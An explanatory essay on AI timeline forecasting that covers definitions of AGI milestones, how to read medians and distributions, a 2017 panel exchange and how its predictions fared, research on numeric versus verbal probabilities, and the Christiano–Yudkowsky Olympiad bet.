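# Should AI safety researchers be expected to give numerical AI timeline forecasts?

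## What is a researcher being asked for when someone asks about AI timelines?

An AI timeline is a person's belief about when artificial intelligence will reach some defined level of capability. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, or transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, are often asked when they expect AI to reach such a level. Many of their colleagues think a serious person should answer with a number, either a date or a probability, though others in the field criticize this expectation.

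### Who asks, and where

The AI safety community is a loose network rather than a profession. It includes academics, staff of nonprofit research groups, safety teams inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials at government institutes that test AI models. Funders such as Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, pay for much of the work outside the companies. Much of the debate takes place on two web forums. LessWrong grew out of the rationalist movement, whose members try to reason well under uncertainty. The EA Forum serves effective altruists, who look for ways to do the most good with limited money and time.

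One person can work in most of these places over a career. Paul Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) at OpenAI, then headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, according to the podcaster Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Williams (2026), describes three beliefs that many people in AI safety circles share. They think AI systems will probably automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. All three beliefs are partly about speed, which helps explain why "what are your timelines?" is a common way to find out where a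 newcomer stands.

The question also comes up in more formal settings. In 2011 the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate on whether AI would lead to an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress. In a sponsor's note to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), it announced a new panel of four AI forecasters for October 2026. Survey organisations put the question to panels of experts. Funders need some answer when they decide whether a ten-year project can produce useful results in time, and so does a student choosing between a doctorate and a job. Sometimes people give their timelines only to stop others guessing. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* after a quarrel with someone who had misread his beliefs, so that he could refer people to it.

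### Until what?

A date means little unless the speaker says what event it refers to. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things people may be forecasting, including the first system with a particular capability, a visible effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone.

Even the term AGI covers different events. Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It requires a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet Alexander's definition but not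 the institute's if it cost too much to run.

AI can also be capable of doing a job years before it is widely used to do it. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI exists in 2031, but AI does not automate more than half of jobs until the late 2030s. If someone asked him when AI will "take over" office work, he could truthfully give either date.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, deals with this by naming a series of milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's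 best human team without AI. It also gave odds for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

People disagree about how much time will pass between the last two milestones. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people with long timelines usually argue that an AI could excel at AI research and still lack the data it needs to master other fields. Two people might therefore agree on when AI research will be fully automated but disagree by decades about when AI will surpass experts in every field.

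### One forecast and its summaries

Suppose a researcher, speaking at the end of 2026, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 75% by the end of 2045, with a 10% chance that it never arrives. These figures outline a probability distribution, which divides 100% among all the possible outcomes. The remaining 15% is the chance that AGI arrives after 2045.

| When AGI arrives | Chance | Average chance per year |
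|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2029–2033 | 25% | 5% |
| 2034–2045 | 25% | about 2% |
| After 2045 | 15% | depends on how far the tail stretches |
| Never | 10% | none |

If this researcher says "my timeline is 2033", the year is normally their median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. They are not predicting that AGI will arrive in 2033. They may give that year only about a 5% chance, and they see a 25% chance of AGI within two years.

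"The likeliest year is 2029" is a claim about the mode, the single most probable year, and it does not follow from the figures above. The years 2027 and 2028 share 25%, so at least one of them has 12.5% or more. For 2029 to be likelier than either, it needs more than 12.5%, which leaves less than 12.5% for 2030 to 2033 combined. The forecast would then have to drop steeply after 2029. Someone might believe this, for instance because they expect a shortage of computing power to cut short a burst of progress, but a listener could not infer it from the median. If the researcher gives 2029 a 14% chance, the odds are still about six to one against that year.

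An average date is a third thing, and here it does not exist. To average dates, one multiplies each date by its probability and adds up the results:

average = Σ (date × probability of that date)

A researcher who thinks AGI may never arrive can't give an overall average arrival date, because "never" has no date to multiply by its probability. Treating "never" as infinitely far away makes the average infinite, whether its probability is 10% or 0.1%. The researcher can give an average only on the condition that AGI does arrive, and that average depends heavily on the far tail. If the chances within each period are spread evenly, the conditional average is 2037 when arrivals after 2045 average 2060, and 2052 when they average 2150. The median is 2033 in both cases.

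The same condition can shift a median. This researcher's median date is 2033, but it is 2032 if we assume that AGI arrives at all. The effect is larger in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Summarizing this as "experts say 2050" omits the condition. Without it, a forecaster with the same views would reach a 50% chance only around 2057.

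Alexander's published forecast is close to the invented one: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His "modal scenario", with AGI in 2031, comes before his median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also gave a forecast with a long tail in August 2026, putting the median for the Automated Coder at January 2030 and the 90% date at October 2070.

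Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the things a well-calibrated person gives a 70% chance, about 70% come true. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and AGI can first arrive only once, if at all, so the evidence has to come from questions that resolve sooner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it. This is useful evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress, but a record over 18 months may not carry over to forecasts of a date decades away.

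Deference means adopting another person's forecast because one trusts that person's judgement. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and within it prefers Lifland's later dates to those of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo also defers to others. His August forecast depended partly on how fast AI's speed-up of programmers' work is growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that this speed-up doubles about every 3.5 months, but he used five months, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and another researcher. Someone who asks for "your timeline" might want the independent view, based on a person's own reasoning, or the forecast after such adjustments, and the two can differ.

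### Scenarios, goals and slogans

Dates attached to AI are often not forecasts. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and others published in April 2025, is a scenario, one detailed course of events written so that readers can picture it and criticise the steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 during the writing, while 2027 remained his modal year. The other authors had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably go more slowly.

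A goal is a date by which someone intends to build something. A company may announce that it aims to have an automated researcher by a certain month while its staff think the chance of success is one in five. The announcement is evidence about the company's plans, and only indirectly about what will happen.

Slogans look the most like forecasts. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether the prediction can be graded, objects that it is the only one of the nine without a definition. Benaich does grade old predictions, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous year's ten. But to grade "AGI 2027", someone will first have to decide what AGI is, and by then some systems will meet one definition and fail another.

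### Four strengths of the norm

People who defend "giving numbers" may be defending quite different rules. The mildest rule allows a researcher to say "30% by 2030" without colleagues treating the precision as a pretence. A community can also encourage numbers by praising people who publish them and setting up places to record them. It can go further and expect anyone who is asked for a number to give one. The strongest rule penalises refusal, so a researcher who answers "I don't know" loses respect, an invitation or a grant.

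Stricter rules need stronger justification. Permitting numerical forecasts is reasonable unless they do so much damage that people should suppress them. Encouraging them requires that they do more good than harm overall, but people with nothing useful to add can still stay silent. Expecting a number on request removes that option, so it is justified only if a number is worth having even from someone who has not studied the question. Penalizing people who do not give one also requires that pressure leads them to reveal what they believe rather than make something up.

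Alexander's list and the AI Futures Project's regular updates show what encouragement can produce, but they are weak evidence for the two stronger rules because their authors volunteered them. A penalty for refusing to give a forecast is also easy to confuse with criticism of the forecast itself. Mowshowitz writes that anyone who does not give superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) an "importantly non-zero chance" of arriving in 2027 is making a clear mistake. He is criticizing a forecast, and the same criticism would apply to a colleague who had promptly answered 0.1%.

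### Explicit forecasts in the second half of 2026

Several forecasters changed their numbers in November 2026, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%. Patel also changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By the end of November, forecasters who did not work at an AI company had stated the following.

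| Date (2026) | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August | Lifland and colleagues | Automated Coder: the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than AI coding | Medians: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| 10 November | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: automated researchers alone are preferable to the best human team without AI | Likely during 2027 |
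| 10 November | Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| 13 November | Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly as early as 2027 |
| 18 November | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| 22 November | Tadepalli | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Not likely by the end of 2027 |

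The AI Futures Project's August dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and its November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows it down by much. A reader who expects governments or companies to slow development should therefore expect later dates. The project's forecasts also go out of date quickly. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029; less than three months later the whole group thought it likely in 2027.

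Other prominent forecasters have ties to AI companies. Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's dates are 13 years apart but refer to different events. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the two compared their views on one event, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave it around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, and they agreed that the gap was not huge.

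## Is it fair to demand a prediction from experts on the spot?

The forecasters who published numbers in 2026 chose when to answer and which events to forecast. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned a panel of AI researchers who had neither choice. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he recalls that most of the panellists were agreeing that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. When the audience's turn came, he asked the panel to name "the least impressive accomplishment" that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years.

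Nobody spoke at first. Eventually two panellists answered, more tentatively than they had talked about AGI. One named a robot that puts away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other felt "quite confident" that no technique would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a language test on which the best recent result was between 50% and 60%.

Yudkowsky does not name the conference, but it was probably the one at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) includes a panel on 7 January about whether and when human-level AI will arrive. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, was on the panel, and Yudkowsky mentions that Hassabis was present. If this was the panel, the two years ended in January 2019.

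### How the two predictions fared

Both predictions came true, but the one about Winograd schemas did not stay true for long. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, defines a schema as a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words and contain an ambiguity, which the changed words resolve in opposite ways. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine what "it" means, so a reader has to know something about fitting objects into containers. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that guesses or always picks the nearest noun scores about 50%, while people usually score above 90%.

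The organisers ran the challenge as a contest only once, in July 2016. The best program scored 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems, which is probably the result the panellist had in mind. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) collects later scores on the standard set of 273 sentences.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules combined with web searches | 57.1% |
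| 2018 | Custom-built language models | 63.7% |
| *January 2019* | *Probable deadline* | |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a general language model | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, a language model given extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a language model trained on a large new set of similar sentences | 90.1% |

The panellist was right in January 2019 but would have been wrong by the end of that year. Yudkowsky had expected a closer result. In October 2017, he suggested that the panellist might be getting nervous, because a paper from within weeks of the conference had reported up to 70%. Kocijan and colleagues list a 70% result from 2017, probably the same one, but it was obtained on a modified version of the test. Scores on modified versions often fail to carry over to the full set.

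The final jump did not mean that computers had acquired common sense. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's organisers, concluded that solving the schemas was a poor measure of it. Word associations alone were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), changing the tense or substituting a synonym could also cause the models to make mistakes. *WinoGrande* (2019) found that RoBERTa scored 79.1% on a harder test of the same kind, against 94.0% for people, though another model passed 91% within about two years. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of puzzle. Anyone who forecasts a test score therefore has to guess how easily people will find shortcuts, as well as how fast AI is improving, so a researcher who understood very well what AGI required could still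 make a wrong forecast about Winograd schemas.

The dishwasher prediction held up longer. *Solving Service Robot Tasks* (2019), a university team's report on a robot competition, still described handling plates and cutlery as a challenge, though the task was to load a dishwasher rather than empty one. On 27 January 2026, the company Figure released a demonstration in which a humanoid robot unloaded a dishwasher, put the dishes in cabinets and reloaded the dishwasher, according to Ngo (2026) in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a four-minute run with no human intervention.

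Whether that run counts depends on what the panellist meant. A robot that empties one dishwasher in a company's demonstration may not do so reliably in a stranger's kitchen. In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), a reporter tried a home-cleaning service in which people a few miles away controlled the humanoid robot. Experts told CBS News, for *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, that wider adoption would take years. The prediction was safe in 2019 on either reading, but someone grading a ten-year version would need to know which reading to use.

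Two correct predictions are weak evidence of reliability. A person whose predictions come true 70% of the time would get both right about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Yudkowsky also asked for the *least* impressive feat, so the best answer was a feat only just out of reach. By that standard, the panellist who chose Winograd schemas gave a better answer than the one who chose a task that took another nine years.

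### From ten years to two

Yudkowsky cared more about the silence before the answers than about the answers. He reasoned that researchers who are confident about what AI will not do in ten years must also know more modest things about what it will not do in two. If they had worked those things out, they would have had examples ready. They had none ready, so he concluded that their confidence did not come from a model of what drives progress in AI. He thought they had been saying what they expected the audience to like.

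For AGI itself, the step from ten years to two is sound. Anyone who gives AGI at most a 3% chance of arriving within ten years must give it at most 3% within two. But a person can have a view about AGI without having one about dishwashers. Suppose a researcher thinks that AGI needs three more conceptual breakthroughs, and that breakthroughs of this size come at random, about once every 15 years. The average number in ten years is then 10/15, or about 0.67, and the standard formula for random events (the Poisson distribution) gives the chance of at least three:

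P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−0.67) × (1 + 0.67 + 0.67²/2) ≈ 3%

This researcher can be 97% confident that AGI is more than ten years away and still have no opinion about what existing methods will achieve in the next two years.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection in a reply to Yudkowsky in October 2017. He listed several views on which AGI could be decades away whatever happened in the short run. For example, problems might become exponentially harder, or machine learning might master many tasks but never all of them. On such views, a surprising success mostly shows that the task was easier than people thought. He gave Go and poker as examples.

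A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought that AI systems were still very weak at transferring what they learned from one problem to another, and that strong AI would need new theoretical ideas. The commenter had these reasons to expect a long wait, but admitted that the reasons "don't actually come with timelines" and that the numbers they had given under pressure were inconsistent with one another. So a person can have reasons to expect a long wait without being able to say how long it will be. The admission also supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that some of the numbers people give have little basis.

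Yudkowsky's best argument against long-range confidence, which doesn't depend on the panel's silence, is that people are unlikely to know which breakthroughs are still needed, or how hard they will be, until all of them have been made. In the example above, the 3% chance of AGI within ten years assumes that three breakthroughs are needed. The chance rises to 14% if only two are needed, and to 49% if only one is. Yudkowsky points out that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they aren't evidence of how often experts are wrong, but they do show that the people closest to a breakthrough can be confidently wrong shortly before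 it happens.

Mowshowitz's defence of long-range views has a weakness too. One of his readers objected that a view is very hard to test if the people who hold it never expect AGI sooner after an impressive success. If they move the date later after disappointments but never earlier after successes, they also break a rule of probability, because a forecaster can't expect new evidence to move a forecast in only one direction. A researcher may have a model without making two-year predictions, but other people will have little means of checking it.

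### Why a good forecaster might have no answer ready

Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky's essay that there will be no unmistakable sign that AGI is near, that safety work should not wait for one, and that prominent researchers had given poor reasons for thinking AGI was far away. But he thought it "entirely unfair" to expect the researchers to have an answer prepared.

He imagined someone with a perfectly detailed model of the future of AI. If Yudkowsky asked this person for the chance that a robot would be putting away dishes within two years, the person could do some arithmetic and reply "3.74%". The question he put to the panel takes much more work, because it has the form of an optimisation problem:

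find the feat x with the lowest impressiveness, such that P(x within two years) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest probability a panellist can give an event while still being "very confident" that it will not happen. To answer, a panellist has to think of many possible feats, estimate the chance of each, discard those more likely than ε and rank the rest by how impressive they are. Even a long list of forecasts prepared in advance would help only if it included feats with probabilities close to ε. One reader with a doctorate in physics told Mowshowitz that they could not hold the meaning of the question in their head all at once.

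The panellist also has to decide what the words mean. People use "very confident" for anything from 90% or less to 99% or more, so ε could be 10% or 1%, and Yudkowsky and the audience may interpret the phrase differently. His essay later describes the task as finding what a model "definitely prohibited", which is stricter than either figure. "Impressive" could mean hard for researchers or exciting to the public, and a robot that puts away plates is hard to build but wouldn't excite the public much.

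Naming a feat may also make it more likely to happen. Yudkowsky joked that the panellists knew that if they named something that was not impossible enough, Hassabis would have DeepMind do it. Mowshowitz took this problem seriously, because a panellist would have to raise the probability of each candidate feat to account for the effect of mentioning it. He wondered whether Yudkowsky's essay had sped up work on dishwashers or Winograd schemas, but offered no evidence.

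### The price of a wrong answer

A panellist who has found an answer still has to decide whether to say it aloud. Mowshowitz thought the panellist had less to gain than to lose. Yudkowsky would learn something about the panellist's intuitions and see that someone was willing to answer. But if the best Winograd score reached 78%, just below the predicted limit, the panellist would look wrong and lucky. If AI did what the panellist had said it couldn't, people might laugh, lose trust in the panellist or panic about AI.

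The risk that at least one panellist will be wrong grows with the size of the panel. If each of ten panellists has a probability r of being right, and their errors are independent, this risk is 1 − r¹⁰.

| Reliability of each answer | Chance that at least one of ten is wrong |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 5% |
| 98% | 18% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 90% | 65% |

If "very confident" means 90%, the panel will probably produce at least one embarrassing failure even though every member is perfectly calibrated. An observer who remembers only that failure will conclude that experts can't predict two years ahead. Mowshowitz doubted that people speaking off the cuff would reach even 98%, and thought a true 98% answer would sound hopelessly cautious to most listeners.

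In practice the errors would not be independent, because one advance in language models could prove several predictions wrong at once. In the extreme case, ten answers that each have a 98% chance of being right are either all right or all wrong. The chance of any failure is then only 2%, but if one panellist is wrong, all ten are.

Panellists asked what AI won't do can protect themselves by naming more ambitious feats. For ten independent answers to carry only a 5% risk of any mistake, each must be about 99.5% likely to be right. "No robot will run a hospital" would be safe, but it would reveal almost nothing about where the speaker thinks AI's limits are. Listeners who punish every mistake should expect answers like this one, or none.

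Mowshowitz thought incentives distort long-range forecasts as well. Someone who says AGI is near looks foolish if it does not arrive and gets little credit if it does, so "decades away" is the safe answer whatever they believe. He therefore thought Yudkowsky was mostly right about what was going on. Unlike Yudkowsky, though, he thought some of the panellists may have had models and seen no advantage in letting those models change their answers.

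### What the silence was evidence of

Silence is evidence that people have no model only if people without one are more likely to stay silent than people with one. Suppose 90% of researchers without a model would say nothing in front of a large audience, and 60% of those with one would also say nothing, for the reasons Mowshowitz gives. An observer who thought a panellist was 50% likely to have no model should then raise that to 60% if the panellist stays silent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). These figures are invented, but the update stays small as long as the question is hard and answering is risky. Fear of looking foolish can silence people who have something to report. Yudkowsky himself makes this point at the start of his essay, using an experiment about students in a room filling with smoke.

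Mowshowitz also took the pause as a good sign, because several prominent people had stopped to think about a hard question and those who answered sounded as uncertain as they were. Yudkowsky gave the panel some credit for this too, but he complained that they seemed to be consulting their knowledge of the field for the first time, after they had already agreed that AGI was far off. His suspicion is reasonable, but their pause over an unfamiliar question can't show how carefully they had considered whether AGI was far off.

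A survey that Yudkowsky cites is better evidence, because its respondents weren't answering in front of an audience. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. When asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers gave a combined forecast that reached 50% after 44 years. A randomly chosen group was asked when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, and their forecast reached 50% only after 121 years. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should have been close together. Part of the gap may be due to the order of the questions, since the occupations group had first given dates for several individual jobs and may have wanted "all occupations" to come well after the hardest of them. Even so, forecasts that move by 77 years when the wording changes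 can't be based on much of a model.

The panellists had also told an audience that AGI was very far away before anyone challenged them. Yudkowsky was asking them to back up that claim, which is easier to defend than demanding a number from someone who has claimed nothing. Some of his defenders add that speakers with influence should expect tougher questions. Both points justify asking the question, but a slow or missing answer still doesn't prove that a person hasn't thought about it.

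Mowshowitz supported a culture in which people state their probabilities when asked, and thought it even better if they bet on them. But he wanted people to be free to speak tentatively, say "I don't know" or say nothing if they had not thought a question through, or if others would take their best guess too seriously or treat it as a commitment. His view supports encouraging people to give numbers without penalising those who don't. He also suggested cheering people who stop to think and then give a real answer, especially when it goes against their own interests. On that view, the two panellists who spoke up deserved applause, but Yudkowsky used the exchange in his essay as evidence that the panel had not been thinking.

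## What do stated numbers make possible that words do not?

The panellist who chose Winograd schemas named a score and a deadline, so anyone can look up what happened. The panel's shared view that AGI was very far off is too vague to check, because "very far" could mean 20 years or 200. People who want researchers to give numbers say that numbers let people see where they disagree, score one another's forecasts and make plans, and that stating one makes it harder for a speaker to avoid correction. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

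### Disagreement behind agreed words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but wrote in their report to President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017), the report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

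People who agree on a phrase can also mean different things by it. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, wrote in a 1964 essay that he and his colleagues had approved a report in 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a probability of about 65%, but when he asked the others, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. US intelligence agencies have since tried to fix the meanings of such words, but "likely" covers 57–71% on one of their scales and 55–80% on a later one.

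Verbal answers about AI timelines can be ambiguous too. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on those threats. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar reports that about 61% of the experts agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072, but only about 36% gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070. The figures for superforecasters were 38% and 26%. The two-year difference can't explain much of this gap, so some people who "agree" that AGI will arrive by a certain date probably give it less than a 50% chance.

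Numbers can also help people find the assumption they disagree about. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, known as the biological anchors report, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain. It then estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. Cotra's median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later. The tournament had asked about some of the same quantities, so Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, and the median moved to about 2090. The largest cause of the change was spending on the biggest training runs. Cotra expected it to double every 2.5 years, while the superforecasters' answers implied 8.4 years. Two people arguing about whether transformative AI was "decades away" might never have discovered that they disagreed about how fast spending would grow.

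The superforecasters' answers were also inconsistent. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. The median superforecaster gave this a 3.75% chance of happening by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100. The chance by 2100 should be at least as high, because it covers all the years up to 2070 as well. Nobody would have noticed the inconsistency if the forecasters had said "very unlikely" both times.

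Finding a disagreement doesn't settle it, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. They looked together for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that even one of the best questions would close only about one of the 20 percentage points between the groups.

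### How much accuracy do words lose?

Friedman and colleagues measured how much information is lost when forecasters use words instead of percentages. They analyzed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date.

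The researchers graded each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The researchers then replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its verbal category's range and scored the forecasts again. If the only categories are "likely" and "unlikely", for example, forecasts of 2% and 45% both become 25%. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

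| Forecasters | Seven official phrases (2015 scale) | Three levels of confidence | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses from rounding look very large partly because their errors were small before rounding. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 25% raises the score to 0.0625. But rounding into two categories also more than doubled their error on the median question, so a few extreme cases don't explain the result.

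The column for the seven official phrases is weaker evidence for using numbers. Most forecasters lost less than 1% of their accuracy when the researchers rounded their answers to these phrases, each of which has a fixed numerical range. A researcher who says "unlikely, by which I mean 20% to 45%" has therefore given listeners most of what a precise percentage would. But the loss from undefined words is probably larger than the table shows, because the method assumes that the reader knows each phrase's official midpoint. Kennedy didn't, and most people who hear that AGI is "unlikely this decade" have no agreed scale to consult.

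When forecasters who weren't superforecasters gave a probability below 15% or above 85%, rounding it to the middle of that range slightly improved accuracy on the median question but reduced accuracy on average. This matters for AGI because people often argue about extreme forecasts, such as a 1% chance of AGI by 2030.

Friedman and colleagues also found that education and mathematical skill did not predict who could make fine distinctions between probabilities. People did better if they had answered more questions, worked in a team or taken a one-hour course in probability. A researcher who dislikes giving percentages could probably learn to give useful ones, at least on questions like those in the study.

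Questions about AGI timelines are not much like the ones in this study. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and the study has no data on forecasts that look several years ahead. Precision was still useful on the study's longer questions, but these lasted months. Each question also had to be clear enough for someone to grade the answer. Philip Tetlock, who worked on the study, later wrote with two colleagues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). Someone who can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance over three months may not be able to do so over 30 years, though the difference between 5% and 50% could still be informative.

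The participants had also volunteered, so the results show little about the quality of numbers that people give because someone insisted.

### Scoring the Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how AI progress would unfold, looked for a prediction they disagreed on that could be checked within a few years. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms early the next year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under conditions that included the contestants' time limits. Christiano gave this 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They bet reputation instead of money.

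In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. People briefly disagreed about whether this met the terms. Yudkowsky had originally talked about the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano wanted an AI built before the contest. The official challenge they had borrowed also required the AI to be open source, a condition Yudkowsky had rejected. But a prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

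A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is one example. Christiano used a logarithmic rule, which depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

score = log₂(probability of the actual outcome)

| Outcome | Christiano (8%) | Yudkowsky (16%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | log₂ 0.08 = −3.64 | log₂ 0.16 = −2.64 | Yudkowsky ahead by 1 bit |
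| No AI wins gold | log₂ 0.92 = −0.12 | log₂ 0.84 = −0.25 | Christiano ahead by 0.13 bits |

Scores closer to zero are better, and a one-bit advantage means a forecaster gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the other did. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours his forecast by two to one. A person who had trusted the two men equally could now give Yudkowsky's view twice as much weight as Christiano's, while a person who had trusted Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky should still trust him twice as much.

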